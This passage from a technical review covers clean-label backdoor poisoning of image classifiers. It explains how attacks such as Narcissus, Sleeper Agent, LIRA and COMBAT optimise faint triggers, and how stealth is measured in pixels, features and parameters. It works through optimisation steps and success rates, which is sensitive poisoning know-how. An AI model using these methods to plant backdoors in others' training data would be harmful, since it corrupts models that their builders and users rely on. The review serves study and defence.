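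*Sleeper Agent* (2021) reports that this attack fails when the victim trains a network from scratch, probably because the new network develops different features from the ones the attacker matched. Its method matches gradients instead of features. Training changes a model's weights according to the gradient of the loss, and patched frogs labelled "bird" would produce a gradient that plants the backdoor. The attacker calculates this gradient on a surrogate model, then perturbs correctly labelled bird photographs until their gradient points in nearly the same direction. Training on these photographs then changes the weights much as training on the mislabelled frogs would. Because the poisoned images also change how the model develops, the attacker periodically retrains the surrogate while making them.

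In both attacks, the trigger is an ordinary visible patch. The optimised perturbation is separate from the trigger, and it is faint and differs from one training image to the next. This hides the attack from people who inspect the training set, but people who watch the live inputs can still see the patch.

### Faint is not the same as optimised

Writers often treat "invisible" and "optimised" triggers as one category, but a trigger can have either property without the other.

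| | Visible | Faint |
|---|---|---|
| Not optimised | BadNets patch | WaNet warp |
| Optimised | Trojaning attack trigger | Liao and colleagues' adaptive mask |

The static mask, the hidden text and colour reduction are in the same category as the warp. The triggers in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* and *Sleeper Agent* are in the same category as the BadNets patch, even though making the training images takes a lot of optimisation. A trigger can also change category, because the attacker may use a faint version in training and a bright one later.

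### What faintness costs

A weak arbitrary pattern is harder for a model to learn. If a single filter covers the whole image, adding a trigger δ raises the filter's output by w · δ, where w is the list of its weights. If the attacker halves the trigger's amplitude, the rise halves, and the weights must double to restore it. But doubling them also doubles the filter's response to clean images that resemble the trigger, and training on those images reduces the weights again. The attacker can counteract this with more poisoned images or longer training.

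The experiments mostly fit this explanation. Chen and colleagues needed 57 poisoned images to reach an attack success rate (ASR) of about 90% with medium-sized black-framed glasses at full strength. When they faded the same glasses to a ratio of 0.2 in the training images, 115 poisoned images gave an ASR of only 22%, even though the glasses were at full strength in the test. On MNIST, with a poisoning rate of 10%, Li and colleagues' model learned a four-pixel patch in 5 epochs and the 500-character text in 20. Wang and colleagues found that ordinary training had trouble converging when the trigger was colour reduction, so they developed a special training procedure. Even with this procedure, the ASR fell when they kept 128 levels per channel, because rounding then changes a value by at most 1.

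The blended noise is a partial exception. The researchers tested it at a ratio of 0.2 after training with ratios of 0.1 and 0.2. Training at 0.2 worked better with 115 poisoned images, but training at 0.1 worked better with 577, at 85.9% against 75.0%. A model trained on enough examples of a weak pattern may become more sensitive to it, so training with a fainter pattern can stop being a disadvantage when the attacker has enough images.

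An attacker can also reduce the drawbacks of a faint trigger by using optimisation to find a pattern that the model already responds to, rather than by strengthening the pattern. Liao and colleagues suggest that their adaptive mask works better than their static one because it is already close to something the model recognises. Their comparison probably overstates this effect, though. Both masks had the same limit per pixel, but the static one changed a quarter of the pixels and the adaptive one changed more, so some of the gain may have come from the larger total change.

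## The case for optimising the trigger within an L-infinity budget

Models learn faint patterns slowly, but the attacker can choose which faint pattern to use. Zeng and colleagues argue that earlier clean-label attacks did not take advantage of this choice. A black-and-white square has nothing to do with birds, so a model can connect the two only by memorising the poisoned images, and it needs many of them if the labels are correct. An attack that uses a pattern models already associate with birds should need far fewer poisoned images.

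An optimised trigger may also require less knowledge of the training data. Turner and colleagues' attack, *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* and *Sleeper Agent* all work best with images from many classes, because the attacker needs a model that can tell the target class from the others. Someone who contributes her own photographs to a face dataset doesn't have those images. Zeng and colleagues describe their trigger as pointing towards the inside of the target class. They expect this direction to depend mainly on what images of that class have in common, and less on where the boundaries with other classes lie. If so, an attacker could find it without seeing the rest of the training set.

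### How Narcissus finds a trigger

If the attacker had the victim's trained model, she could search for the single pattern that makes the model most confident about birds:

minimise Σ L(f(x + δ), t) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The sum runs over the attacker's photographs of the target class, and t is the target label. The loss L falls as the model f becomes more confident in t. The attacker designs the trigger before the victim has trained a model, so she uses a surrogate model as f.

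The search uses only photographs of birds, although the trigger must later work on photographs of frogs and trucks. The reasoning is that a pattern that adds evidence of a bird to every bird photograph will also add it to other pictures.

The attacker trains the surrogate in two stages. She first trains it on public images that suit the general task but contain none of the victim's classes, which gives it general visual features. Zeng and colleagues used Tiny-ImageNet for the attack on CIFAR-10 and a different collection of celebrity faces for an attack on a face recogniser. She then trains the surrogate for five more epochs on her target-class images, so that it learns what sets that class apart. Training on both sets at once works about as well, but with two stages she can reuse the first stage whenever she picks a new target.

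The trigger starts as a grid of zeros. In each round, the attacker takes a batch of target-class images and calculates how the loss on each image would change if she changed each entry of δ. She averages these gradients over the batch, takes a small step that lowers the loss, and clips the result:

δ ← clip(δ − γ · average of ∇L(f(x + δ), t)), with every entry kept between −ε and ε

Here ∇L is the gradient with respect to δ, and γ is the step size. The gradient for one photograph partly reflects that bird's pose and background. Averaging across photographs cancels changes that help on one and hurt on another, while changes that help on most add up over 1,000 rounds. If the average gradient keeps moving an entry of δ in the same direction, the entry reaches the limit and clipping keeps it there. This is probably why nearly all the values of the Narcissus trigger that Tajalli and colleagues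 measured are at or near 16/255.

Finally, the attacker adds the trigger to a few randomly chosen bird photographs, leaves their labels unchanged and submits them. The victim trains on them as usual.

The second stage of surrogate training helps, but training for too long can cancel the gain. On CIFAR-10, the ASR was 85.9% without this stage, 97.4% with five epochs and 83.8% with fifteen. Zeng and colleagues suggest that an overtrained surrogate is already so confident about birds that the trigger has little loss left to reduce. The best number of epochs varies, though. With only 150 rounds of trigger updates, fifteen epochs gave 90.5% and five gave 77.2%.

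### A linear example

Suppose a model's score for "bird" is the output of a single filter that covers a whole CIFAR-10 image. A trigger δ then changes the score by w · δ, where w is the list of the filter's 3,072 weights. The largest increase within the budget comes from moving every value by the full 16/255, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. If the absolute weights average 0.01, the score rises by

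3,072 × 0.01 × 16/255 ≈ 1.93

A 3×3 patch covers 27 values. Even if the attacker could change each by 1 in the right direction, the score would rise by at most 27 × 0.01 = 0.27 at the same average weight. To match the faint pattern, the patch would have to cover weights about seven times larger than average.

A trigger that covers the whole image also needs the right direction for each change. If the attacker chose each direction by coin toss, about half of the changes would lower the score. With weights of equal size, the typical net effect would be 0.01 × 16/255 × √3,072 ≈ 0.035, about a fifty-fifth of the optimised pattern's effect, even though both patterns are the same size by the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms.

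The attacker also has only the surrogate's weights. Suppose their signs match those of the victim's weights for three quarters of the values. The other quarter of the changes then reduce the gain, which falls by half to 0.96. That is still more than three times the patch's maximum, so a rough surrogate may be good enough.

Unlike in this example, a real network's response to one pixel depends on the others, so the best direction varies between images and changes as the trigger grows. This is why the attacker needs many averaged steps and can't just read off the signs of the weights. A classifier also compares scores, so raising "bird" by 1.93 changes the answer only if "frog" was ahead by less than that, or if the trigger also lowers the "frog" score enough to close the gap.

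The most important difference is that poisoning changes the weights. The model doesn't need to respond to a patch in advance, because it learns to detect the patch from the poisoned images. The linear example compares the triggers before this learning. It gives a reason to expect an optimised trigger to need fewer poisoned images, but it can't show which trigger works better when the attacker has plenty of them.

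### Results with very few poisoned images

Zeng and colleagues compared Narcissus with earlier attacks on three datasets. PubFig contains photographs of 83 public figures, and its training set had 12,454 images. The table shows the ASR in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Attack | Labels | CIFAR-10, 25 of 50,000 images | PubFig, 3 of 12,454 | Tiny-ImageNet, 50 of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
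| Narcissus | true | 97.4 | 99.9 | 85.8 |
| BadNets patch | false | 88.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| BadNets patch | true | 2.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Blend | false | 78.0 | 30.2 | 0.5 |
| Blend | true | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Turner and colleagues' attack | true | 3.2 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* | true | 4.9 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| *Sleeper Agent* | true | 6.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |

The last two attacks aim to make the model label images of one chosen class as another, so their figures cover only images of that source class. None of the attacks changed clean accuracy much, because they poisoned so few images.

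On CIFAR-10, the mislabelled patch is only nine points behind Narcissus. On Tiny-ImageNet, every attack except Narcissus fails completely, including the patch. Fifty poisoned images are very few for a network that has to learn 200 classes. The researchers also randomly cropped, rotated and flipped the training images, which they say makes triggers harder to memorise. In Tajalli and colleagues' tests, the patch did work on Tiny-ImageNet at six times this poisoning rate. Narcissus therefore has its clearest advantage over a mislabelled patch when the attacker can contribute only a few dozen images.

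The gap is much wider when the labels have to be correct. On CIFAR-10, the patch, the blended picture and Turner and colleagues' attack all needed 70% of the bird photographs to be poisoned before their success rates passed 90%. Accuracy on clean birds fell from 94% to about 85%, while every other class stayed above 89%, so a user who compared the classes could notice the drop. Narcissus needed only 0.5% of the bird photographs and barely affected accuracy on clean birds.

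The experiments used only one target class per dataset, such as "bird" for CIFAR-10 and "bullfrog" for Tiny-ImageNet, so they can't show how much the result depends on the target class. The result also doesn't hold on every dataset. In Tajalli and colleagues' tests, Narcissus mostly failed on Imagenette at 0.3% poisoning.

### How much the stronger test trigger contributes

The headline results for Narcissus, including the 97.4%, rely on tripling the trigger to 48/255 at test time, so they don't describe a trigger that stays within 16/255 throughout. The tripling isn't unfair to the other attacks compared, most of which used full-contrast patches at test time.

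*COMBAT* (Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested Narcissus on CIFAR-10 without tripling the trigger. With 25 poisoned images and a budget of 16/255, the ASR was 47.9%, a drop of about 50 points. The lack of tripling probably accounts for most of the drop, but perhaps not all of it, because the target class and some training settings also differed. In the linear example, tripling the trigger raises the gain in the target's score from 1.93 to 5.78.

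Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, found a similar gap. They poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, or 500 images, all with correct labels. Narcissus reached 92% in its original setting and 50% when they limited the trigger to 16/255 at test time as well. Their surrogate was a small nine-layer network, which may explain why they did no better with 500 images than Huynh and colleagues did with 25.

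The same paper tests whether optimisation is necessary. Yu and colleagues made a random pattern by setting each value to plus or minus the full budget, and used it as the trigger for every image. They compared it with a universal perturbation optimised on a surrogate without aiming at a particular class. The table shows the ASR in per cent on a ResNet-18 at 1% poisoning, with the same budget in training and at test time.

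| Trigger | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Random pattern | 12 | 99 |
| Universal perturbation | 51 | 92 |
| Narcissus | 50 | 92 |

Their ASR also counts images of the target class, so a score of about 10% means no effect. At 16/255, the random pattern had almost no effect, while the two optimised patterns worked about half the time. This fits the linear example, in which a random pattern of the same size barely affects an unpoisoned model.

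At 32/255, however, the random pattern beat both optimised ones. One possible reason is that stronger noise also obscures the photograph, so the network has to rely on the pattern, as in Turner and colleagues' attack. On a cleanly trained network, the average loss for the correct class rose from 2.40 with the random pattern at 16/255 to 6.28 at 32/255. Optimisation therefore seems to matter when the budget is tight, and doubling the budget can make it unnecessary, at least for an attacker with 500 images. These experiments don't include the random pattern at 32/255 with only 25 images.

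Very small budgets weaken Narcissus but don't stop it. When Zeng and colleagues cut the budget in the training images to 2/255, poisoning 25 images still gave an average ASR of 30.6%, though it varied by about eight points. The ASR generally rose with the budget, while clean accuracy hardly changed.

### Surrogates that don't match the victim

An optimised trigger would be much less useful if the attacker had to know the victim's architecture. Zeng and colleagues tested every combination of surrogate and victim among three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, again with 25 poisoned images. In the table, each row is a surrogate, each column is a victim network, and each entry is the ASR in per cent.

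| Surrogate | ResNet-18 | GoogLeNet | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 97.4 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| GoogLeNet | 99.5 | 100 | 100 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 82.1 | 100 | 87.8 |

Using the victim's own architecture as the surrogate gave no consistent advantage. Against EfficientNet-B0, a ResNet-18 surrogate did better than an EfficientNet-B0 one. GoogLeNet, the most accurate classifier of the three, was the best or joint best surrogate in every column. The researchers conclude that the surrogate's accuracy matters more than its similarity to the victim, because an accurate model has learned better what distinguishes the target class. Three networks are too few to establish this, but Yu and colleagues' weaker results with a small surrogate are consistent with it.

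The surrogates had also trained on different images from the victim's, except in the target class. This supports the claim that the attacker needs little information about the rest of the training set, although she still needs a surrogate.

### Learning the trigger and the classifier together

A malicious trainer has more freedom, because she can adapt the classifier to the trigger as well as the trigger to the classifier. Doan, Lao and colleagues, in *LIRA* (2021), train both together. Their trigger comes from a second network, the generator g, which takes an image and produces noise for that particular image:

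x′ = x + g(x), with ‖g(x)‖∞ ≤ ε

The noise differs from image to image, so the attacker has to run the generator on each input she wants the model to misclassify. The classifier trains on clean images with their true labels and on triggered images with the attacker's labels, weighting the two losses equally. The generator trains to lower only the loss on triggered images.

The best weights for each network depend on the other's weights, and training can stall if both change at every step. Doan and colleagues therefore train the classifier for an epoch against a fixed copy of the generator while they update a second copy, which then replaces the fixed one. After 50 epochs they freeze the generator and continue training only the classifier.

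They set the budget to 0.005. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is little more than one step on the scale from 0 to 255. The ASR was 100% on MNIST, CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and Tiny-ImageNet, and clean accuracy was about the same as with WaNet, the warping attack. Forty people who knew how the attack worked tried to separate original traffic signs from triggered ones. They got 50.4% wrong, compared with 28.0% for warping in Nguyen and Tran's test. They judged about 60% of both the originals and the triggered images genuine, so they evidently couldn't tell the two apart.

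Changing LIRA's budget anywhere between 0.001 and 0.1 made no significant difference to the attack, whereas the budget matters a lot in Narcissus. The attacker in Narcissus only supplies data, so she has to find a pattern that the victim's ordinary training will pick up from a few images. LIRA's attacker controls the training and can keep adjusting the classifier until it responds to whatever the generator produces. In the linear example, she would choose w as well as δ. LIRA is therefore weak evidence about what a data supplier could do with the same budget. The smallest budgets may also be impractical, because a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of a pixel-value step and would disappear if the attacker saved the image with whole-number pixel values.

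COMBAT applies a similar alternation to clean-label poisoning, where the attacker controls only the data. Huynh and colleagues point out that the victim's model will have trained on poisoned images, so a surrogate trained only on clean images is an imperfect stand-in. In each round, they update the surrogate on a batch that includes some poisoned target-class images, then update the generator so that this surrogate classifies triggered images as the target class. In their comparison, this did clearly better than using a fixed clean surrogate.

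The generator's loss has two further terms. One keeps the noise small, and the other encourages noise that still lets a separate, cleanly trained classifier recognise the true class of triggered images. The researchers added the second term because the generator tended to produce noise that fooled models with no backdoor. Without this term, the ASR was 94.7% on a model trained with poisoned images and 91.3% on one trained without any, so poisoning added only 3.4 points. With the term, the two figures were 97.7% and 6.6%.

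The next table compares COMBAT with Narcissus on CIFAR-10, without tripling the Narcissus trigger. The figures are the ASR in per cent.

| Setting | Narcissus | COMBAT |
|---|---|---|
| Budget 10/255, 5% poisoning | 89.1 | 97.7 |
| Budget 16/255, 25 poisoned images | 47.9 | 72.3 |
| Budget 4/255 | 70.1 | 83.2 |

COMBAT does better in every comparison, but its attacker trains the generator and surrogate on images from every class, and the Narcissus attacker doesn't have all those images. The budgets aren't quite equal either, because COMBAT's stated budget covers only the noise it adds, and its trigger then blurs the whole image slightly. A pixel near a sharp edge could change by more than the stated budget.

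COMBAT's triggers usually transfer to other architectures. With a ResNet surrogate, the ASR on CIFAR-10 was 87.1% for a small vision transformer and above 97% for two other convolutional networks. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it was only 23.1% for the transformer. Huynh and colleagues attribute this to the subset's size, as 13,000 training images may be too few to train a transformer well. On a face dataset with more than 160,000 images, the same kind of transformer reached 99.8%.

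### What the generalisation bound proves

A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. Yu and colleagues prove two such bounds for clean-label backdoors. Let N be the number of training images and ρ the share of the target class that the attacker has poisoned. For clean accuracy, they show that with high probability

error on new clean images ≤ (4 − 2ρ)/(1 − ρ) × error on the poisoned training set + a remainder

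For a network of fixed size, the remainder shrinks towards zero as N grows. The proof sets the poisoned images aside and applies a standard bound to the rest, which are still a fair sample of clean data. The result holds for any trigger, faint or visible. The factor in front of the training error is 4 even with almost no poisoning, so the bound is loose. The factor rises to about 4.2 if the attacker poisons 10% of the target class, and to 6 at 50%. The bound is informative mainly when the network fits its training set almost perfectly, as large networks often do.

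It is harder to guarantee that the trigger works. In clean-label poisoning, the training set contains triggered birds but no triggered frogs with the label "bird". A network could fit all of it and still classify a triggered frog as a frog. Yu and colleagues therefore need three conditions on the trigger:

1. When a cleanly trained network sees a triggered bird, it gives "bird" a low probability.
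2. The triggers for birds resemble the triggers for other classes. A single pattern for all images meets this condition exactly.
3. Poisoning changes the network's score for "bird" by about the same amount whether the network sees the trigger alone or on top of a photograph.

Under these conditions, the share of images on which the trigger fails is at most a constant times the network's training loss divided by ρ, plus terms that shrink as the training set grows and as the trigger comes closer to meeting the conditions. Dividing by ρ is a serious limitation because it makes the guarantee weakest when very few images are poisoned, which is where Narcissus appears to have its clearest advantage. In the Narcissus experiment on CIFAR-10, ρ was 0.5%, so the bound multiplies the training loss by 200.

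The third condition is also hard to check. Yu and colleagues show that it can hold if the trigger is a "shortcut", meaning it lets a simple linear rule separate the poisoned images from the clean ones. Their proof makes further assumptions about the networks, which they verify for linear functions and some simple transformations of them, but not for deep networks. The bounds apply to any training method, so they don't account for how gradient descent picks one solution over another. Yu and colleagues list this as a limitation and say simpler conditions would be desirable.

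The condition about triggered birds also conflicts with the Narcissus objective. A Narcissus trigger should make a clean network more confident that a bird is a bird, whereas the theorem requires the network to stop recognising the bird. The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so Narcissus can still work, though the theorem doesn't explain why. The theorem is closer to the reasoning of Turner and colleagues, who made the birds hard to recognise so that the model had to learn the square.

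Yu and colleagues used the theorem to design a trigger. Over most of the image, they add adversarial noise computed separately for each photograph, which hides its true class. In the top left corner, they add a shortcut pattern that is similar for every image. With 1% poisoning and a limit of 16/255 in both training and test images, the ASR was 93%, compared with 22% for adversarial noise alone and 30% for a shortcut alone. This result strongly supports optimising under a tight budget, but it doesn't support the idea that the trigger must point towards the target class. The universal perturbation also did as well as Narcissus without aiming at any class. Hiding the bird may be at least as effective as reinforcing it, though it requires more data. Yu and colleagues made their triggers using half of the training set, with images from all ten classes, while a Narcissus attacker needs only the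 birds and some loosely related public images.

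## The case that invisible pixels do not make a backdoor stealthy

Tajalli and colleagues argue that an L-infinity budget is weak evidence of stealth, because someone can also look for a backdoor in the model's features or parameters. They call a measurable trace in the images, features or parameters a footprint. They also argue that nobody can measure stealth, since no finite list of checks covers every way of searching, so a claim of stealth should name the place where the footprint is small. They measured footprints for the same ten attacks, datasets and architectures as their success rates.

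### Image measures that disagree

The table shows some of their image measurements. The first three columns come from CIFAR-10 and the last from Imagenette. Higher values mean a larger change, except for SSIM, where 1 means the images are identical.

| Trigger | L-infinity | L2 | SSIM | LPIPS (Imagenette) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 0.811 | 2.84 | 0.956 | 0.015 |
| Blend | 0.191 | 4.92 | 0.784 | 0.203 |
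| WaNet warp | 0.173 | 1.42 | 0.978 | 0.014 |
| Narcissus, training images | 0.063 | 3.43 | 0.818 | 0.113 |
| Narcissus, test images | 0.188 | 9.98 | 0.532 | 0.428 |

The Narcissus trigger in the training images has one-thirteenth the L-infinity norm of the patch, but its L2 norm is about a fifth larger because nearly all of its values are at or near the limit.

Structural similarity (SSIM) is an attempt to compare images more as people do. It slides a small window over both images, compares the average brightness, the contrast and the arrangement of light and dark at each position, and averages the results. If the trigger doesn't affect a window's average brightness, the score for that window is

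(2 · cov(x, x′) + c) / (var(x) + var(x′) + c)

Here var is the variance of the pixel values in the window, cov is the covariance between the original and the triggered values, and c is a small constant, usually 0.0009 for values from 0 to 1.

Suppose a trigger moves each pixel value up or down by 16/255 in a pattern unrelated to the photograph. The structural similarity (SSIM) score is 0.30 in clear sky, where the pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.02, and 0.95 in a bird's feathers, where the standard deviation is 0.2. The same budget can therefore badly damage a smooth part of a picture while barely affecting a textured part.

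The BadNets patch scores 0.956 because the score is an average over windows, and most windows don't overlap the patch. The average understates how visible the patch is, since a person can spot a black-and-white square in the corner even if the rest of the image is unchanged.

LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, compares two images by passing them through a network trained on photographs and measuring how far apart the network's internal values are. It weights the differences to match people's judgements of which images look alike. By this measure too, the Narcissus training trigger changes Imagenette photographs far more than the patch does. But LPIPS may somewhat overstate how visible optimised triggers are. Gradient descent selects them for their effect on a network's internal values, and LPIPS could register that effect even where people see nothing.

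WaNet's L-infinity norm is nearly three times that of the Narcissus training trigger, but WaNet does better on the other three measures. Most image measures in the study ranked the triggers similarly. L-infinity was the main exception, and sometimes nearly reversed the order.

### Stronger triggers at test time

The two Narcissus rows in the table describe the same attack. Zeng and colleagues triple the trigger's strength on live inputs, which lowers the SSIM from 0.818 to 0.532. In the sky and feathers example, tripling lowers the score from 0.30 to 0.05 for the sky and from 0.95 to 0.70 for the feathers. The L2 norm rises slightly less than threefold, probably because more pixels reach pure black or white and can't change further.

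Their argument that live inputs get less review is plausible for a car's camera, because the system has to respond in real time, but not for an entrance where a guard watches the screen. They left the tripling out of their physical-world test because an attacker can't control the exact pixel values a camera records.

Other attacks also use a stronger trigger at test time than in training. On CIFAR-10, the trigger's L2 norm rises from 2.06 in training images to 6.77 at test time for Adap-Patch, and from 2.63 to 4.97 for Adap-Blend.

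The budget can also differ between datasets. On Tiny-ImageNet, Tajalli and colleagues measured an L-infinity norm of 0.20 for the Narcissus trigger in training images and 0.59 at test time, about three times the values on the other datasets. The 99% success rate of Narcissus on Tiny-ImageNet therefore does not show how well a trigger with a 16/255 budget would work.

### Clusters in the features

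Just before its final classification layer, a ResNet-18 represents an image as 512 numbers, called features. If the features of poisoned images form a separate cluster, a defender may be able to find those images even if they look normal.

The silhouette score measures this separation. For each image, let a be its average distance to images in its own group, clean or poisoned, and b its average distance to the other group. The score is

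(b − a) / max(a, b)

averaged over all images. A score near 1 means two distinct clusters, and a score near 0 means that the groups overlap. Tajalli and colleagues calculated it on a two-dimensional map of the features.

On CIFAR-10 at 5% poisoning, the poisoned images separated from the clean ones about equally well for three triggers that look very different to people. The patch scored 0.507, colour reduction (BppAttack) 0.500 and Narcissus 0.491. At 0.3% poisoning, the patch scored 0.355 and Narcissus −0.007, although Narcissus still had an attack success rate of 98.9%. Narcissus's correct labels probably help hide its poisoned images, because a poisoned image labelled "bird" still shows a bird and can be grouped with the clean bird images. At 5%, half of the target class carries the trigger, which may be enough for the model to treat those images as a separate group.

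A second measure compares triggered test images with clean ones along the directions the model uses to distinguish classes. On this measure, Narcissus at 0.3% poisoning scored 1.90 and the patch scored 2.54. Narcissus had almost no footprint in the training set's features, but a substantial one when the attacker used the trigger.

Cluster scores also depend on how researchers draw the clusters. With WaNet, the poisoned images form subgroups by original class, which lowers the silhouette score even though the images aren't well hidden among the clean ones. Tajalli and colleagues therefore propose a measure that compares each subgroup separately with clean images of the target class. On CIFAR-10, though, ranking attacks by this measure on the two-dimensional map correlated only moderately (0.52) with ranking them in the original 512 dimensions.

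### Sensitive channels in the parameters

Each layer of a convolutional network has many channels, one for the output of each filter. A backdoor may depend on a few channels that react strongly to the trigger, and a defender who finds these channels can remove them.

Tajalli and colleagues use two existing measures of this. Channel influence (UCLC) is an upper limit on how much a channel can amplify a change in its input, calculated from the weights alone. Trigger-activated change (TAC) is the average change in a channel's output caused by adding the trigger to clean images. Xu and Koffas (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, use TAC for analysis but point out that it requires the trigger, which a defender normally doesn't have.

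A channel can be influential without reacting to the trigger, or react to it without affecting the answer. A large trigger will also change the outputs of a clean model. Tajalli and colleagues therefore add a combined score:

(TAC in the backdoored model / TAC in a clean model) × UCLC

The table shows the values for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 5% poisoning, except for DFBA, which uses no poisoned images.

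| Model | Channel influence | Trigger-activated change | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6.09 | – | – |
| BadNets | 6.59 | 3.90 | 16.2 |
| WaNet | 6.33 | 10.7 | 9.30 |
| BppAttack | 9.42 | 8.50 | 21.0 |
| Narcissus | 7.37 | 6.23 | 2.15 |
| Grond | 3.60 | 2.43 | 1.87 |
| DFBA | 17.8 | 413 | 10.2 |

Warping and colour reduction change the channels' outputs more than the patch does, and the same holds on the other three datasets at this poisoning rate. This fits Xu and Koffas's conjecture that a model needs a stronger internal response to a faint trigger because the trigger changes the pixels less. Their attack, Grond, has the smallest values in the table. It uses a faint optimised trigger and a training procedure that spreads the backdoor over many channels.

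Narcissus has a low combined score even though its trigger-activated change is larger than the patch's, probably because the score involves dividing by the clean model's response. An arbitrary square hardly affects a clean model's channels, so the patch's ratio is large, but Narcissus searches for a pattern that models already respond to, which makes its ratio small. So a low combined score may mean that the attack uses features the model would have had anyway, not that the trigger has little effect inside the model.

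Single values of these measures can mislead. Retraining with a different random seed typically changes UCLC and trigger-activated change (TAC) by about 17%, more than the gap in influence between the clean model and the patched one. DFBA uses one channel per layer, which gives it a very large TAC, but its combined score is moderate because the researchers average that score over all channels in the last convolutional layer.

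### No attack has a small footprint everywhere

To compare the three places, Tajalli and colleagues ranked the attacks within each dataset and averaged the ranks over all measures. The next table gives these averages on a scale from 0, the smallest possible footprint, to 1, the largest.

| Attack | Image | Features | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Blend | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
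| WaNet | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BppAttack | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Adap-Patch | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Adap-Blend | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Narcissus | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Grond | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| DFST | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| DFBA | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

The Narcissus trigger has the largest image footprint of all ten attacks, despite its L-infinity limit, but its footprint inside the model is fairly small. The visible patch shows the opposite pattern. Colour reduction has the smallest image footprint, but its parameter footprint is as large as the patch's.

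The image column depends heavily on the choice of measures. L-infinity is one of ten, and two of the others, mean squared error and a signal-to-noise ratio derived from it, always give the same ranking as each other. Most of the ten penalise a small change to every pixel more than a large change to a few. By L-infinity alone, the Narcissus training trigger would be among the smallest. The column is good evidence that the trigger isn't small by most measures, but weaker evidence that people would notice it before they noticed the patch.

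On average, making the trigger invisible only slightly reduced how much the attack stood out in the features, with WaNet and BppAttack both scoring just below the patch. Xu and Koffas write that attacks with invisible triggers can stand out even more than visible ones, but the averages don't support this as a general rule.

Tajalli and colleagues also ranked 76 combinations of attack, dataset and poisoning rate by each measure and checked how well the rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means the orders are the same, 0 means they are unrelated and a negative value means they tend to be opposite. The average correlation was 0.66 among image measures, 0.57 among feature measures and 0.27 among parameter measures. It was −0.11 between image and feature measures and −0.24 between image and parameter measures.

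The study's evidence that image measures can't substitute for the others is much stronger than its evidence for a trade-off in which a fainter trigger needs a more conspicuous mechanism inside the model. The negative correlations are consistent with such a trade-off, but the 76 combinations come from only ten attacks. When the researchers allowed for this, the 95% interval for the image–parameter correlation ran from −0.41 to 0.07, which is also compatible with no relation. One pair of measures, the L1 norm and the combined parameter score, did have a clearly negative correlation. Some of it may come from how the combined score is defined, because a larger trigger usually changes a clean model more and so lowers the ratio.

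The feature rankings for VGG16 were close to those for ResNet-18. The vision transformer's rankings were less similar, partly because several attacks failed on it. The existing parameter measures rely on convolutional channels, so the researchers had no parameter results for transformers.

### Why a failed attack looks stealthy

With 5% poisoning on Imagenette, BppAttack reached an attack success rate of 73.6% and a trigger-activated change of 59.2. With 0.3% poisoning, the success rate was 1.0% and the change was 0.39. Measured by trigger-activated change, the weaker attack is about 150 times stealthier, but only because the model has learned almost no backdoor.

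To check whether such failures explain their results, Tajalli and colleagues removed every combination with a success rate below 60%, and then every one below 80%. BppAttack still had the smallest footprint in the image, Adap-Patch in the features and Grond in the parameters. At the 80% threshold, though, Adap-Patch and Grond each had only one combination left.

Adap-Patch and Grond were therefore each retrained 14 more times on CIFAR-10. Adap-Patch's silhouette scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.20 across its 15 runs, while the lowest among 28 comparison models was 0.37. Grond's channel influence ranged from 3.44 to 4.60, while the lowest among the comparison models was 6.04. Luck in a single training run can't explain these gaps. However, both attacks overlapped with the comparison models on two other measures, and the comparison models covered only BadNets, Blend, WaNet and BppAttack.

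A small image footprint barely reduced the success rate, since BppAttack and DFBA had the smallest ones and still succeeded close to 100% of the time. The two Grond models with the smallest parameter footprints had lower success rates, at 76.6% and 92.9%.

### What people notice

None of the image measures can replace a test with people. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, ran one with 20 participants. Their attack targets people who enlarge a small dataset with images generated by Stable Diffusion. After telling participants what triggers typically look like, the researchers asked them to find the one poisoned image in sets of five. They prepared 200 sets for each of three datasets.

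On average, participants chose the wrong image 80.22% of the time, compared with the 80% expected from random guessing. The rate was 80.78% for small CIFAR-10 images and 79.45% for photographs of cars, so larger pictures didn't noticeably help.

This is good evidence that a poisoned image can get past a reviewer who has been warned. It doesn't show that limiting pixel changes keeps a trigger hidden, because Xiang and colleagues limit the change inside the generator's compressed representation of the image, not in the pixels. They also note that generated images contain unavoidable flaws that make triggers harder to identify. A faint pattern on an ordinary photograph might be easier to find.

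*Hide and Seek* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022), an earlier and much larger study, was less favourable to attackers. It tested ten backdoor attacks and ten attacks based on adversarial examples, using six datasets, 24 image measures and more than 1,500 questionnaire responses. Most of the attacks made changes that people could see. Some of the image measures were useful guides, but measured image quality still differed considerably from what people noticed. The attacks included patches and colour filters as well as faint noise, so the overall result doesn't show how visible a 16/255 pattern is.

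In *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020), 130 people judged single images without seeing the originals. They called images with adversarial noise at a budget of 16 "natural and realistic" 77.3% of the time, compared with 19.0% for images with an adversarial patch. These were adversarial examples, not backdoors, but the visible difference between faint noise and a patch should be similar. All three kinds of image in the test were altered, so the results don't show whether people would have rated untouched photographs higher than 77.3%.

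### In defence of the norm bound

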